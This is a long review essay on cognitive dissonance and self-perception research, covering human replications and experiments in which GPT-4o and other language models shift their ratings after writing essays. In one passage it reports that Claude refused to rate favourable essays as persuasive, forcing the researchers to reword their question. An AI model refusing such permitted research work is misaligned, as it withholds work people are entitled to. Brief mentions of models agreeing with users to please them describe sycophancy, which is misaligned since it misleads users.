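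One likely reason is that students differ in how much they care. A student whose parents can barely pay the present fees will hate writing in favour of higher ones and will still oppose them afterwards. The relationship was between discomfort and students' final attitudes, so these initial differences would hide any effect of discomfort on attitude change.

The order of the questions may also matter, because students gave their attitude first and described their feelings later, from memory. Students who had already come to support the policy might have felt better by then and remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Vaidis and colleagues mention a related idea, that people who reappraise the situation may change their attitude and feel less bad about it. Festinger expected discomfort to remain in people who had tried and failed to reduce their dissonance.

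Each of these explanations could save the theory, but they also show that the relationship between discomfort and change is a weak test of it. The theory says that discomfort drives change, so people who feel more discomfort should change more. It also says that change relieves discomfort, so people who have changed should feel less of it. The theory could therefore fit a relationship in either direction. Vaidis and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say the study was not designed to examine the role of feelings.

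The replication therefore supports the claim that arguing against one's own view is uncomfortable, but it provides no evidence that the discomfort causes the change in attitude. To test that, researchers would have to alter the discomfort directly, as Zanna and Cooper tried to do with the pill, but with many more than ten people in each group.

### Replies to the replication

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the same data by how much freedom of choice students reported, rather than by the instructions they had received. They found that students who wrote in favour of the unpopular policy changed their attitudes to match it only if they reported high freedom. The researchers take this as support for the original theory, and suggest that changes in laboratories since the early studies may explain the failed replication.

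Sleegers and colleagues, who include several of the replication's authors, answer that this is a correlation, because the experimenters randomly assigned the instructions but not how free students felt. A student with strong views on fees may feel pushed into writing the essay and also be hard to persuade. Some people may feel in control of their lives and also be relaxed about changing their minds. Among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed less, and Sleegers and colleagues point out that dissonance theory does not obviously explain this. Students also rated their freedom after reporting their attitude, so those who had become more favourable to the policy may have judged the essay more voluntary in hindsight.

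A more serious objection is that the students under orders did not feel compelled enough. Their average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. The dissonance researchers Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argued in another commentary that these students may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Pauer and colleagues made the similar point that, under modern consent procedures, everyone is told that taking part is voluntary. If dissonance needs only a moderate sense of freedom, both groups could have felt free enough, and would then have changed equally.

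Sleegers and colleagues agree that students under orders felt freer than in most earlier studies. But they found nine earlier studies in which people under orders felt even freer, and researchers had interpreted all nine as supporting dissonance theory. They add that nobody has established that such a threshold exists, and that the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues assumes a steady relationship between felt freedom and attitude change. If so, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have affected attitudes, but the replication found no effect.

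Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also objected that many sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so students might have blamed their discomfort on masks and other precautions, as Zanna and Cooper's participants could blame the pill. But blaming the precautions should also have removed the difference between the policy essay and the neutral one. They also suggested that a short unrelated task at the start might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a short task could remove would hardly ever appear in ordinary life.

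The weight of these objections depends partly on the quality of the earlier evidence. Sleegers and colleagues collected 103 earlier studies that used the essay method and varied choice. The average study had fewer than 17 people per condition. A comparison of two groups needs 86 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43, a fairly typical size in social psychology, and none of the earlier studies had that many. None had registered its analyses in advance, and only two had shared their data. With so many small studies, journals could have published many chance results while failed experiments went unpublished. The choice effect may still be real, but the earlier studies are a weak reason to doubt the new result. Sleegers and colleagues say that the replication does not disprove dissonance theory, because it tested only one of several methods.

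*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a plan for a further analysis of the same data. Its hypotheses include a stronger effect in more individualistic countries and in people who see themselves as more independent of others. If these hypotheses are right, an average over many countries could hide a choice effect in some of them, although a large hidden effect is less likely because results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

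*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint written in response to the debate, looks for evidence outside the laboratory in studies of military conscription, humiliating initiations in American student fraternities, and religious groups whose prophecies failed. Dissonance theory suggests that people in these situations will justify what they have been through. But the preprint reports that conscripts do not come to justify their service, harsher initiations do not predict greater solidarity, and groups do not tend to survive a failed prophecy. It concludes that the effect is fragile and depends on the setting.

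This evidence bears more on Festinger's general theory than on the choice effect. Initiations test whether people value what they have suffered for, and failed prophecies test how believers respond to contrary facts. Conscripts have a strong external justification, since the law compels them to serve, so the theory predicts little change in their attitudes. The students under orders, by contrast, did move towards the policy. One difference is that the students had to think of reasons for the policy, whereas conscripts can serve without having to argue for the army.

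### Self-persuasion

People may change their minds simply because they have come up with arguments and found some of them convincing, which psychologists call self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may recall that the library closes early for lack of money. She already knew this, but may not have connected it with fees before. Her attitude can shift even if she feels no discomfort about having written the essay.

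This idea is older than dissonance theory. Festinger and Carlsmith describe experiments by Janis and King in 1954 and 1956, in which people improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with. These speakers moved further towards that view than people who only listened to a speech, or who read out a prepared one while concentrating on their delivery. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith considered Janis and King's evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive.

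Self-persuasion fits the main results of the replication well. Students who wrote in favor of the policy had to think of arguments for it whether they had agreed to write or been ordered to, so both groups' attitudes should shift by about the same amount. Students who wrote the neutral essay thought of arguments about something else, so their attitudes should shift less. Dissonance theory can also explain the difference between the essays, but only if researchers drop a prediction they had relied on since the 1960s, that attitudes shift more when people choose to write the essay.

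The one-dollar experiment is harder to explain by self-persuasion. Both groups of paid students had to tell the woman that the tasks were fun, so both had the same opportunity to convince themselves. Self-persuasion would predict a difference only if the students paid one dollar had argued more inventively. But that experiment had 20 students per group, compared with more than a thousand in the replication.

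Vaidis and colleagues don't rule out self-persuasion, but they argue that dissonance theory better explains why students felt uncomfortable and conflicted. They make the same argument against self-perception theory, the rival view that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour. The argument would be stronger if students who felt more discomfort had also changed their attitudes more. The students may have disliked writing the essay and separately found some of its arguments persuasive.

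Researchers could separate dissonance from self-persuasion by asking people who already mildly support a policy to write in its favour. These people have no inconsistency to resolve, so dissonance theory predicts no change, while self-persuasion predicts that they could become more favourable. Researchers could also give each finished essay to another student with the same initial opinion. If the reader's opinion changes as much as the writer's, the arguments alone are enough to explain the change. However, people who improvise arguments are usually persuaded more than people who read them, because they choose the arguments that appeal to them.

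A model's essay stays in its context window word for word, so self-persuasion would be hard to distinguish from the effect of having the essay in context. To separate the two, a researcher can give the same essay to a second copy of the model, which has the same initial opinions. Psychologists can't do this with people because they can't find a reader identical to the writer.

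## The essay experiment on GPT-4o

Psychologists have also given the essay task to a language model. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay about Vladimir Putin and then rate him. They expected the essay to influence the ratings simply because it was in the context window. Unexpectedly, the ratings also depended on whether they had offered the model a choice of essay.

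### The procedure

Lehr and colleagues entered their prompts on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with its memory feature switched off. Most conversations began by asking GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words on Putin, supposedly for a future study. In the free-choice version, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose whether to present him as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. Dissonance researchers have long used this kind of instruction with students. In the ordered version, they told it which side to take and added, for example, "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." In the control conversations, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution in statistics.

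The researchers then gave GPT-4o a task they described as unrelated. They told it to give its "true perceptions" of Putin and not to base its answers on the previous task. They wanted to stop the model from assuming that anyone who asks for a flattering essay about Putin must like him. They asked it to rate his overall leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision, each from 1 to 7. Each question replaced the one before it in the conversation, so GPT-4o never had its other ratings in context.

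GPT-4o's ratings varied from day to day and between accounts, so the researchers ran the conversations in sets, one from each condition, on the same day and account. When the model refused to write the essay, which was rare, they discarded the conversation and started again. Leaving out refusals is less of a problem than in experiments with people, because the conversations all came from the same model.

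### The results

The first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay, all with the free wording. Compared with the control, GPT-4o rated Putin higher after writing a favourable essay (d = 2.16) and lower after writing a hostile one (d = 1.80).

The second study compared the free and ordered wordings, with 150 conversations in each of six conditions. The ratings below combine the answers to the four questions and are in standard deviations, where zero is the average of all 900 conversations.

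| | Ordered | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after favourable essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Rating after control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Rating after hostile essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Favourable essay against control (d) | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Hostile essay against control (d) | 1.37 | 1.83 |

Most of the shift did not depend on choice. Compared with the control, the favourable essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations when GPT-4o was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it was given a choice. The hostile essay lowered the rating by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. The ordered essays therefore produced about three quarters of the shift that the freely chosen ones did, whereas in the textbook account people hardly change their attitudes under orders. The remaining quarter is the effect of choice, which was statistically significant for both essays.

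If we compare the free and ordered groups directly, the choice effect looks weaker for the hostile essay (d = 0.25) than for the favourable one (d = 0.98). Lehr and colleagues explain that the free wording also raised ratings slightly whatever the essay was about, which reduced the measured choice effect for the hostile essay and inflated it for the favourable one.

GPT-4o's verbal and numerical ratings did not always match. It sometimes described Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on the scale, but gave him a 3.5. The researchers had not planned for this, so they scored the words and the numbers separately and used the average. The choice effect was also significant when either score was used alone.

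These figures come from the January 2025 preprint. When Lehr and colleagues published the work in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year, they changed "cognitive consistency" in the title to "cognitive dissonance", which is one particular explanation for the shift.

### Comparing the size with people

Lehr calls the effects statistically enormous in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*. The favourable essay had an effect size of d = 2.75, about ten times what the 39-laboratory replication found for students who freely wrote in favour of an unpopular policy.

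However, d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of answers within each group, and a model's answers have very little spread. Students differ in how much they care about tuition fees, while a group of conversations is one model answering the same question many times. In a pilot study about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, GPT-4o rated him 5 in all 15 conversations after a free favourable essay and 4 in all 10 after the free control essay. Because neither group had any spread, the one-point difference makes d infinite.

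Points on the scale are fairer to compare. After free essays, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher if it had written for him than if it had written against him, and his effect on Russia 2 points higher. The students who wrote for the policy ended up about half a point above those who wrote a neutral essay, on a nine-point scale. GPT-4o's figures compare two opposite essays, so only about half of each is comparable to the students' half point. The model still moved further than the students, perhaps two or three times as far.

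### Whether the essay conflicted with a view

Dissonance theory is about people who act against their own attitudes, and it isn't clear that GPT-4o had an attitude toward Putin to act against. In the first pilot, after writing a control essay, it rated his leadership at about 4, labeled "neither good nor bad" on the scale. Neither the positive nor the negative essay strongly contradicts that rating, but both moved it by more than a point.

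In the third pilot, the researchers asked about Putin's leadership style. GPT-4o rated it 2.9, already below the midpoint, after being ordered to write a control essay, and 2.0 after being ordered to write a hostile one. Dissonance theory does not predict this drop, because the hostile essay agreed with the model's existing view and left no inconsistency to resolve. Self-persuasion could explain it, as could the model's tendency to continue a hostile text in a hostile way.

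Dissonance might still explain why the model shifted more when it was free to choose, so much of the debate depends on what caused that extra shift.

### The check on essay quality

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it was free to choose, and those essays might then have influenced it more. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how positive they were, how highly the author seemed to think of Putin, and how clear the writing was. The researchers had also planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to rate favourable essays as persuasive, so they asked instead how satisfying the argument would be to someone who shared its viewpoint.

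Claude rated the free favourable essays slightly more positive than the ordered ones (6.41 against 6.28 out of 7), which fits the idea that differences between the essays caused the choice effect. But it also rated the free hostile essays slightly more positive than the ordered ones (1.14 against 1.04), even though GPT-4o rated Putin lower after the free ones. When the researchers controlled for all of Claude's ratings, the estimated choice effect fell only from 0.56 to 0.53.

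So the tone of the essays probably does not explain the choice effect. Claude's four overall scores could still miss something, such as an opening sentence warning that the essay gives only one side. A stricter test would swap the essays, so that those written under the ordered prompt followed the free-choice prompt, and vice versa. If the extra shift still occurred with the free-choice prompt, the prompt would be responsible. If it occurred with the free-choice essays instead, the essays would differ in an important way that the scores missed.

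### The claim of selfhood

Lehr and colleagues conclude from the choice effect that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self. They argue that if favourable text simply led to more favourable text, it would not matter whether the model had chosen to write it, but choice did matter. The main theories of why choice matters in people all involve the person relating the act to themselves. On Festinger's account, for instance, a student who chose to write the essay has to reconcile it with what she believes. Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o must therefore have something that serves as a reference point in the same way.

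The word "functional" limits the claim to behaviour. Lehr and colleagues say the model is most likely mimicking human characteristics, and that their results don't show consciousness or free will. In Dolan (2025), *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, Lehr says the model behaves as if it were processing information in relation to itself.

Even this limited claim doesn't follow from the choice effect alone. People may respond to choice because they have a self, but something without a self could respond to it for other reasons. For example, readers discount a hostage's praise of his captors because they know he was forced to say it, and they can do this without relating the praise to themselves. A model that has learned how people usually treat forced statements might discount an ordered essay too, whoever wrote it.

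### The critique and the reply

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that the results can be explained without an analogue of a self. They point out that everything a model does depends on its context window, so a "context window effect" is not an alternative to other explanations. The words "freely choose" are also in the context window. They add that models can respond strongly to trivial changes in a prompt, even in its formatting, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the choice effect differs from these responses.

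The point about the context window is true, but it doesn't explain why the model's answers changed. Everything people do depends on their neurons, and we can still ask whether a student changed her mind because of discomfort or because of a good argument. Lehr and colleagues used "context window effect" more narrowly, to mean that the tone of earlier text carries over into later text. The choice effect is evidence that tone isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other effects of the wording.

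Lehr and colleagues' own pilots give some support to the point about trivial changes. In the third, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership style 2.94 after an ordered essay about the normal distribution and 2.52 after a free one (d = 0.68). ChatGPT's memory feature was still on, and for some reason it saved a memory in every free control conversation and in none of the ordered ones. The researchers suspect that this affected the ratings. If so, an irrelevant detail changed them by 0.42 points.

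In the main study, the free-choice wording raised ratings after a favourable essay and lowered them after a hostile one, each compared with its own control. A quirk of the wording that raised or lowered all ratings could not produce this pattern. The researchers had also registered the design before they ran the study. The choice effect is therefore probably real for these prompts, although these results don't show what in the wording caused it.

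Cummins and colleagues also ran their own experiments, repeating Lehr and colleagues' first study in three ways, with either GPT-4o writing the essay or the user supplying it. They used the chat website first, then OpenAI's API. In the third version, they put the whole exchange and the essay into a single message, with labels showing who wrote what. GPT-4o rated Putin more favourably after a favourable essay than after a hostile one in every condition, including those where the user had supplied all the text.

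This is good evidence that the model's ratings can shift even when it did not write the essay, but authorship could still affect the size or cause of the shift. Cummins and colleagues present the results in a bar chart and do not say in the text whether the shift was equally large when the model wrote the essay and when the user did. A model might also agree with a user's essay to please the user, but be consistent with its own essay for some other reason. The experiments do not test the choice effect, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, in which every prompt had the free wording.

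Cummins and colleagues go too far when they deny that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. In other experiments, the speaker labels seem to have changed how much a model's opinions shifted.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as a person, noting that they had said from the start that it was mimicking people. They also offer new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Such data could do this by showing that the same essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings more when the model wrote it than when the user did. That would still not show whether the choice effect came from choice or from some other feature of the wording.

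### A textbook effect that people did not show

The model therefore showed the textbook choice effect, which the replication with students in 39 laboratories did not find. Lehr and colleagues treat the effect as established in people. Their preprint's main reference list includes Pauer and colleagues' reanalysis of the replication, but not the replication itself.

Decades of books and papers describe how people in dissonance experiments are supposed to behave. GPT-4o's training text very probably included many of these descriptions, most of them written before the replication. The model might only have to recognise the situation to respond as expected, whereas a student has to experience it. Lehr and colleagues' free prompt closely follows the classic instructions, so the model could have continued the conversation as the textbooks describe. This is possible even if, as Lehr says in the Harvard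 article, dissonance is not known to be embedded in language in the way that group biases are.

According to textbooks, people who are ordered to write an essay change their attitudes little, but GPT-4o's ratings moved by almost a full standard deviation in that condition. If the model was copying the textbook pattern, it did so poorly. The essay's tone may have caused most of the shift, with the textbook pattern adding a little.

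The model might also have learned from stories, news and ordinary conversation that a forced statement reveals less about the speaker than a voluntary one. This would produce a choice effect even if the model had never encountered a psychology experiment. Or the effect might come from wording such as "I insist", which could make the model treat the essay as an exercise.

The 900 conversations can't separate these explanations, because each essay had only one wording of the free prompt and one of the ordered prompt. The large number of conversations shows that the difference between those prompts was not luck, but not that it would persist if the prompts were reworded. Researchers could test this by writing fifty versions of each prompt, some polite, some blunt and some without the word "choose". If the effect appeared in most of them, a quirk of phrasing would be unlikely to explain it.

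Researchers could also tell the model, politely, that a coin toss had decided which side it should take. This would remove the choice without the insistent tone of an order. If tone matters, the model's ratings should shift as much as after the free wording, and if choice matters, they should shift about as much as after an order. Textbook knowledge would be harder to distinguish from a general understanding of forced statements, because both predict the same result. Separating them might require a model trained on text with the psychology literature removed.

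Pilots with other leaders suggest that the choice effect depends on how strongly the wording emphasises the choice. According to the Harvard article, replications with essays about the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and about El-Sisi confirmed the result. In one pilot about Xi, with 20 conversations per condition, the essays changed the ratings but choice had no significant effect. The researchers then added a question after the essay, asking GPT-4o to agree that it had freely chosen to write it, or that it had not had a choice. Choice then had a large effect on the ratings after both the favourable essay (d = 0.91) and the hostile one (d = 1.12).

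A reminder like this might strengthen people's feeling of having chosen. With a model, it also adds a statement about choice to the context window, partly in the model's own reply. Either the feeling or the added text could explain the larger effect.

### Agents that follow a theory

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) built simulated people that explicitly follow a psychological theory and put them through classic experiments. Each simulated person is a language model, Gemma 2, playing a character with a personality and a set of memories. Another part of the program describes the situation and decides what happens after each action, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game.

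Before a character acts, the program has the model answer a series of questions. For a character built on Festinger's theory, the model summarises the situation, lists three of the character's attitudes and three of its beliefs, and looks for inconsistencies among them. If it finds an important one, the program records that the character is uncomfortable. The model then proposes three ways to resolve the inconsistency by changing an attitude, a belief or a plan. It picks the most plausible, which the program adds to the character's memory.

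For example, a character called Priya has spent half an hour turning 48 pegs, and an experimenter offers her five dollars to tell the next participant, Bob, that the task was enjoyable. Priya found it tedious and considers five dollars a small amount. The program can detect the conflict between what she thinks and what she is about to say, and she could resolve it by deciding that the task had its good points.

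Matyas and colleagues built similar characters for Aronson's theory, in which conflicts matter only if they threaten a person's sense of being moral or competent, and for self-perception theory, which doesn't require inner conflict. They tested the characters in the boring-task experiment, in one where people rate items they have to choose between, and in one where people expect to suffer something unpleasant. All three kinds of character changed their attitudes as the original researchers had reported. A fourth kind, built without any theory, did not change its attitude in any condition.

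The program tells each character to look for conflicts and resolve them, so it is unsurprising that a character changes its attitude. The researchers also adjusted the simulations by hand until they gave stable results. At first every character started in the same place, such as a café, which conflicted with some of their personalities and created dissonance unrelated to the experiment. Matyas and colleagues consider these adjustments part of their method, because making them reveals conditions that the original theories left unstated. But because of the adjustments, matching the published results is weak evidence for the theories. All three theories matched, so the results do not favour one over another.

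The character without a theory is more relevant to GPT-4o. The boring-task experiment is among the most famous in psychology, so Gemma 2 had very likely encountered it in training, but the character did not show the expected change. This suggests that a model does not automatically reproduce a textbook result when placed in the same situation. GPT-4o may still have done so, since it is a different model and was playing itself rather than an invented person. It also had a 600-word essay about Putin in its context window when it gave its ratings. A character who tells Bob that the pegs were fun produces far less text praising the task, which might be why its attitude stayed the same.

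### Uncertainty as a possible counterpart of conflict

None of these experiments measured anything inside a model that might correspond to discomfort. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) looked for something related, but they use "dissonance" to mean a conflict between a model's stated view and outside evidence, rather than between its view and its own act.

The researchers asked four models how far they agreed with 12 claims about health, on a seven-point scale. Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own answer. The researchers presented this statement as a finding and varied both its source, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its supporting evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. Then they asked for the model's view again. All four models changed their views little on clearly false claims and more on exaggerated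 or overly absolute ones.

For two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B, Qi and Lerman could also read the probabilities that the model gave to the seven possible answers. They measured the model's uncertainty by how widely these probabilities were spread:

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. The result is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 if it gives all seven answers equal probability. A model that is evenly split between "agree" and "somewhat agree" scores 0.36.

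They used this to measure how much the model's uncertainty changed after it was given the contrary evidence, and to compare the model's reported confidence with the certainty in its probabilities, which is 1 minus the uncertainty. If the evenly split model reports 90 per cent confidence, that exceeds its certainty by 0.9 − 0.64 = 0.26.

In Llama, views changed more when uncertainty changed more, after adjusting for the strength of the source and the evidence (r = 0.19). In Qwen, views changed more when the gap between claimed and internal certainty was larger (r = 0.18). Both relationships are weak, each accounting for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation, and neither measure predicted changes of view in both models. The results are also correlations, so they don't show that uncertainty causes a model to change its view.

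Uncertainty also differs from discomfort. Someone can be unsure which of two restaurants is better without feeling any pressure to decide. To play the role of discomfort in Festinger's theory, uncertainty would have to rise when a model wrote against its own view, lead to the change in attitude, and fall afterwards. Researchers could use Qi and Lerman's method to help test the first and last steps in an essay experiment, by reading the probabilities for each rating before the essay, just after it, and after the model had given a new opinion. To test whether uncertainty leads to the change, they would have to alter the uncertainty directly.

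### Repeating the experiment on other models

Lehr told Dolan in June 2025 that he did not know how consistently the result would replicate or whether other models would show it. Both questions still seem open for the choice effect, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Results do not always carry over from one model to another, even within the same company. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models persuasive messages about moral questions and varied how far the recommended answer was from the correct one. The distance had a significant linear effect on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but not on GPT-4o or GPT-5.4.

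A commercial service can also change during a study. Two pilots showed clear choice effects and a third did not, so Lehr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o between pilots. An open model would avoid this problem because researchers could run every wording on the same saved weights. They could also examine the model's internal activity, which they could not do with GPT-4o.

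## Self-perception in people

If GPT-4o has nothing like discomfort, dissonance may be the wrong human theory to compare it with. Self-perception theory explains attitude change without assuming any discomfort. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed it in 1967 as another explanation of the dissonance experiments, and expanded it in 1972. On his account, a student who has told someone that a dull task was fun notices what he said, considers why he might have said it, and concludes that he must have quite liked the task.

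### Bem's theory

Bem claimed that people learn about their own attitudes and emotions partly from their behaviour and its circumstances. He also claimed that when their inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in the same position as an observer. In his example, a woman who is asked whether her husband likes brown bread may say that she supposes so, since he is always eating it. Bem thought the husband might well answer the same way about himself.

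The word "partly" is important. Sivacek (1978), in *A Critical Appraisal of Self-Perception Theory*, describes Bem as proposing that people have no direct knowledge of their inner states and must infer them. That version is hard to believe, because someone with toothache knows it without observing their own behaviour. Bem limits the claim to cases where inner cues are weak, which allows for toothache and firm opinions but also makes the theory harder to refute. Whenever people ignore their own behaviour, a defender can reply that their inner cues must have been strong. To avoid this, researchers have to find out beforehand how strong the cues are.

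In 1981, Chaiken and Baldwin identified people whose attitudes towards environmentalism were well or poorly defined, and gave each person one of two questionnaires. One asked whether they had ever done things such as recycling, so most could answer yes. The other asked whether they always did them, so most had to answer no. People with poorly defined attitudes described themselves as more in favour of environmentalism after the first questionnaire than after the second. The questionnaires had little effect on people with well-defined attitudes. Being reminded of different parts of their past was therefore enough to change how people with poorly defined attitudes described themselves, even though they had done nothing new.

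### Guessing a stranger's attitude

If people judge themselves as an observer would, observers should be able to predict the results of a dissonance experiment. Bem tested this with Festinger and Carlsmith's boring-task experiment. He had 75 students listen to a recording about a young man who had done the tasks. A third heard only about the tasks. The others also learned that he had accepted either $1 or $20 to recommend the tasks to a woman, and heard him do it enthusiastically. All the students then guessed how he would rate the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5.

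| | No speech | Twenty dollars | One dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' ratings in the original experiment | −0.45 | −0.05 | +1.35 |
| Observers' guesses | −1.56 | −1.96 | +0.52 |

The observers' guesses were too low in every condition, but they correctly expected the man who took one dollar to like the tasks best. They could not feel any discomfort he might have had, so this result does not require discomfort.

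The match between the observers' guesses and the original students' answers doesn't mean the students arrived at their answers in the same way. A doctor can tell from a man's limp that his knee hurts, but the man doesn't learn it from his limp. Jones and colleagues objected in 1968 that Bem's observers did not know what the speaker had thought before he spoke, whereas the speaker had just been bored for an hour. When observers were told more about people's initial attitudes, their guesses no longer reproduced the dissonance results.

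Bem and McConnell replied in 1970 that people may not have their earlier attitude in mind either. They asked students who had written an essay against their own view to recall the opinion they had given a week before. The students tended to report their new opinion as the one they had always held. This weakens the objection, although the change of opinion, whatever its cause, might have made the old one hard to recall.

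### Discounting as a calculation

Bem's observers seem to have given less weight to the praise when the speaker had a good reason to offer it whether or not it was sincere. Psychologists call this discounting. If one cause is enough to explain an act, the act is weaker evidence of any other cause.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how this works. Let L mean that the speaker liked the task and B mean that he praised it:

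$$P(L \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(B \mid L)\,P(L) + P(B \mid \text{not } L)\,P(\text{not } L)}$$

Suppose an observer starts with no idea whether the speaker liked the task, so P(L) is 0.5. (All the numbers here are invented.) For small pay, the observer thinks that someone who liked the task would praise it with probability 0.9, and someone who didn't with probability 0.3. After the praise, the probability that the speaker liked the task is

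$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.75$$

For large pay, nearly anyone would praise the task, so the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85. The result is then

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

The speaker said the same thing in both cases. But someone who liked the task is three times as likely to praise it for small pay as someone who didn't, and only about 1.1 times as likely for large pay. An order has the same effect as large pay, because people tend to obey whether or not they agree. Self-perception theory therefore predicts the choice effect, as dissonance theory does.

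The formula also clarifies the objection about prior attitudes. Suppose the speaker clearly remembers being bored and starts with a probability of only 0.1 that he liked the task. Small pay then raises it to 0.25 and large pay to 0.11. The observer's estimates differ by 0.22 between the two payments, but the speaker's differ by only 0.14. The more certain the speaker was to begin with, the less his own words should influence him, which restates Bem's condition about weak inner cues.

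In this calculation, paid praise may barely raise the probability that the speaker liked the task, but it can't lower it as long as people who like a task are at least as likely to praise it as people who don't. Yet Bem's observers guessed that the man paid twenty dollars liked the tasks slightly less than the man who made no speech. This difference may be chance, since each condition had only 25 observers. Or the observers may have taken the payment as a sign that the tasks were dull, since people rarely pay others to do something enjoyable.

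### Prizes for drawing

If people discount behaviour that has an outside reason, rewarding someone for a favourite activity could make them enjoy it less. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) tested this with 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others drew and then received the same certificate as a surprise. The rest drew and received nothing.

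A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out during free play, and observers recorded how much the children used them. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 18.1 per cent for those who had got the certificate as a surprise and 16.7 per cent for those who had got nothing. The certificate therefore reduced children's interest only if they had known about it while they were drawing, when it could serve as their reason to draw.

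Dissonance theory explains little of this result, because children who like drawing and then draw have no inconsistency to resolve. But simple discounting doesn't fully explain it either. The children had drawn for pleasure many times before, which was evidence that they liked it. One session with an outside reason to draw should have added little to that evidence, without cancelling it. A child might instead have taken the offer of a prize as a sign that drawing was a chore.

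Children that young may not reason in this way. Karniol and Ross (1976) told children stories about a child who played with a toy and sometimes got a reward for it. Older children tended to think that the rewarded child liked the toy less, but many of the youngest thought that the rewarded child liked it more. If nursery-school children don't discount other people's interest in an activity when there is a reward, they may not discount their own. The prize may have reduced their interest in some other way, for example by making them hurry, so that drawing was less fun.

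The effect has held up fairly well, though psychologists have disagreed about how general it is. In 1994, Cameron and Pierce combined the existing experiments and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest, except when people expect a tangible reward just for doing the activity. A larger analysis five years later found that expected tangible rewards reduced interest more broadly, and tended to do so more in children than in college students. Praise increased the interest people reported (d = 0.31), though it tended to help children less. Discounting alone doesn't explain why praise and prizes have opposite effects, since both are reasons to do something. The usual explanation is that people also take praise as a sign that they are good at the activity.

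### Smiles and pens

People might also infer their emotions from their facial expressions. Laird (1974) asked participants to contract particular facial muscles without telling them that they were smiling or frowning. Participants reported feeling happier when they smiled and angrier when they frowned, and they found cartoons funnier when they were smiling.

The best-known version of this experiment did not replicate well. Strack, Martin and Stepper reported in 1988 that people rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale while holding a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, than while holding it between their lips. When 17 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016, the average difference was 0.03 points. A later collaboration tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants reported feeling happier when they copied a photograph of a smile or moved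 the same muscles on instruction, but the evidence that holding the pen had this effect was inconclusive.

Bem's self-perception theory would predict only a weak effect in the pen experiment, because someone with a pen between his teeth has an obvious explanation for the shape of his mouth and little reason to infer that he is amused. The failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence against the theory. But the versions that did find one are easier for participants to see through, since a person who has just copied a smile may guess the purpose of the next question.

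### Defending a choice that was not made

In most of these experiments, it is hard to tell whether people inferred an attitude from an act or reported the attitude that led to it, because people's behaviour usually reflects attitudes they already had. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people false information about what they did.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain their choices between photographs of faces. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, a researcher showed each participant photographs of two women whom an independent group had judged equally attractive. The participant pointed to the one they preferred. The researcher then handed over the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, the researcher used a card trick to hand over the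 other woman's photograph instead.

Each of 120 participants saw 15 pairs, and the researchers switched three of them. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the switches at the time. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when it included switches they claimed afterwards to have noticed. In the other cases they usually explained why they had preferred the woman they had rejected. One man said he liked this woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

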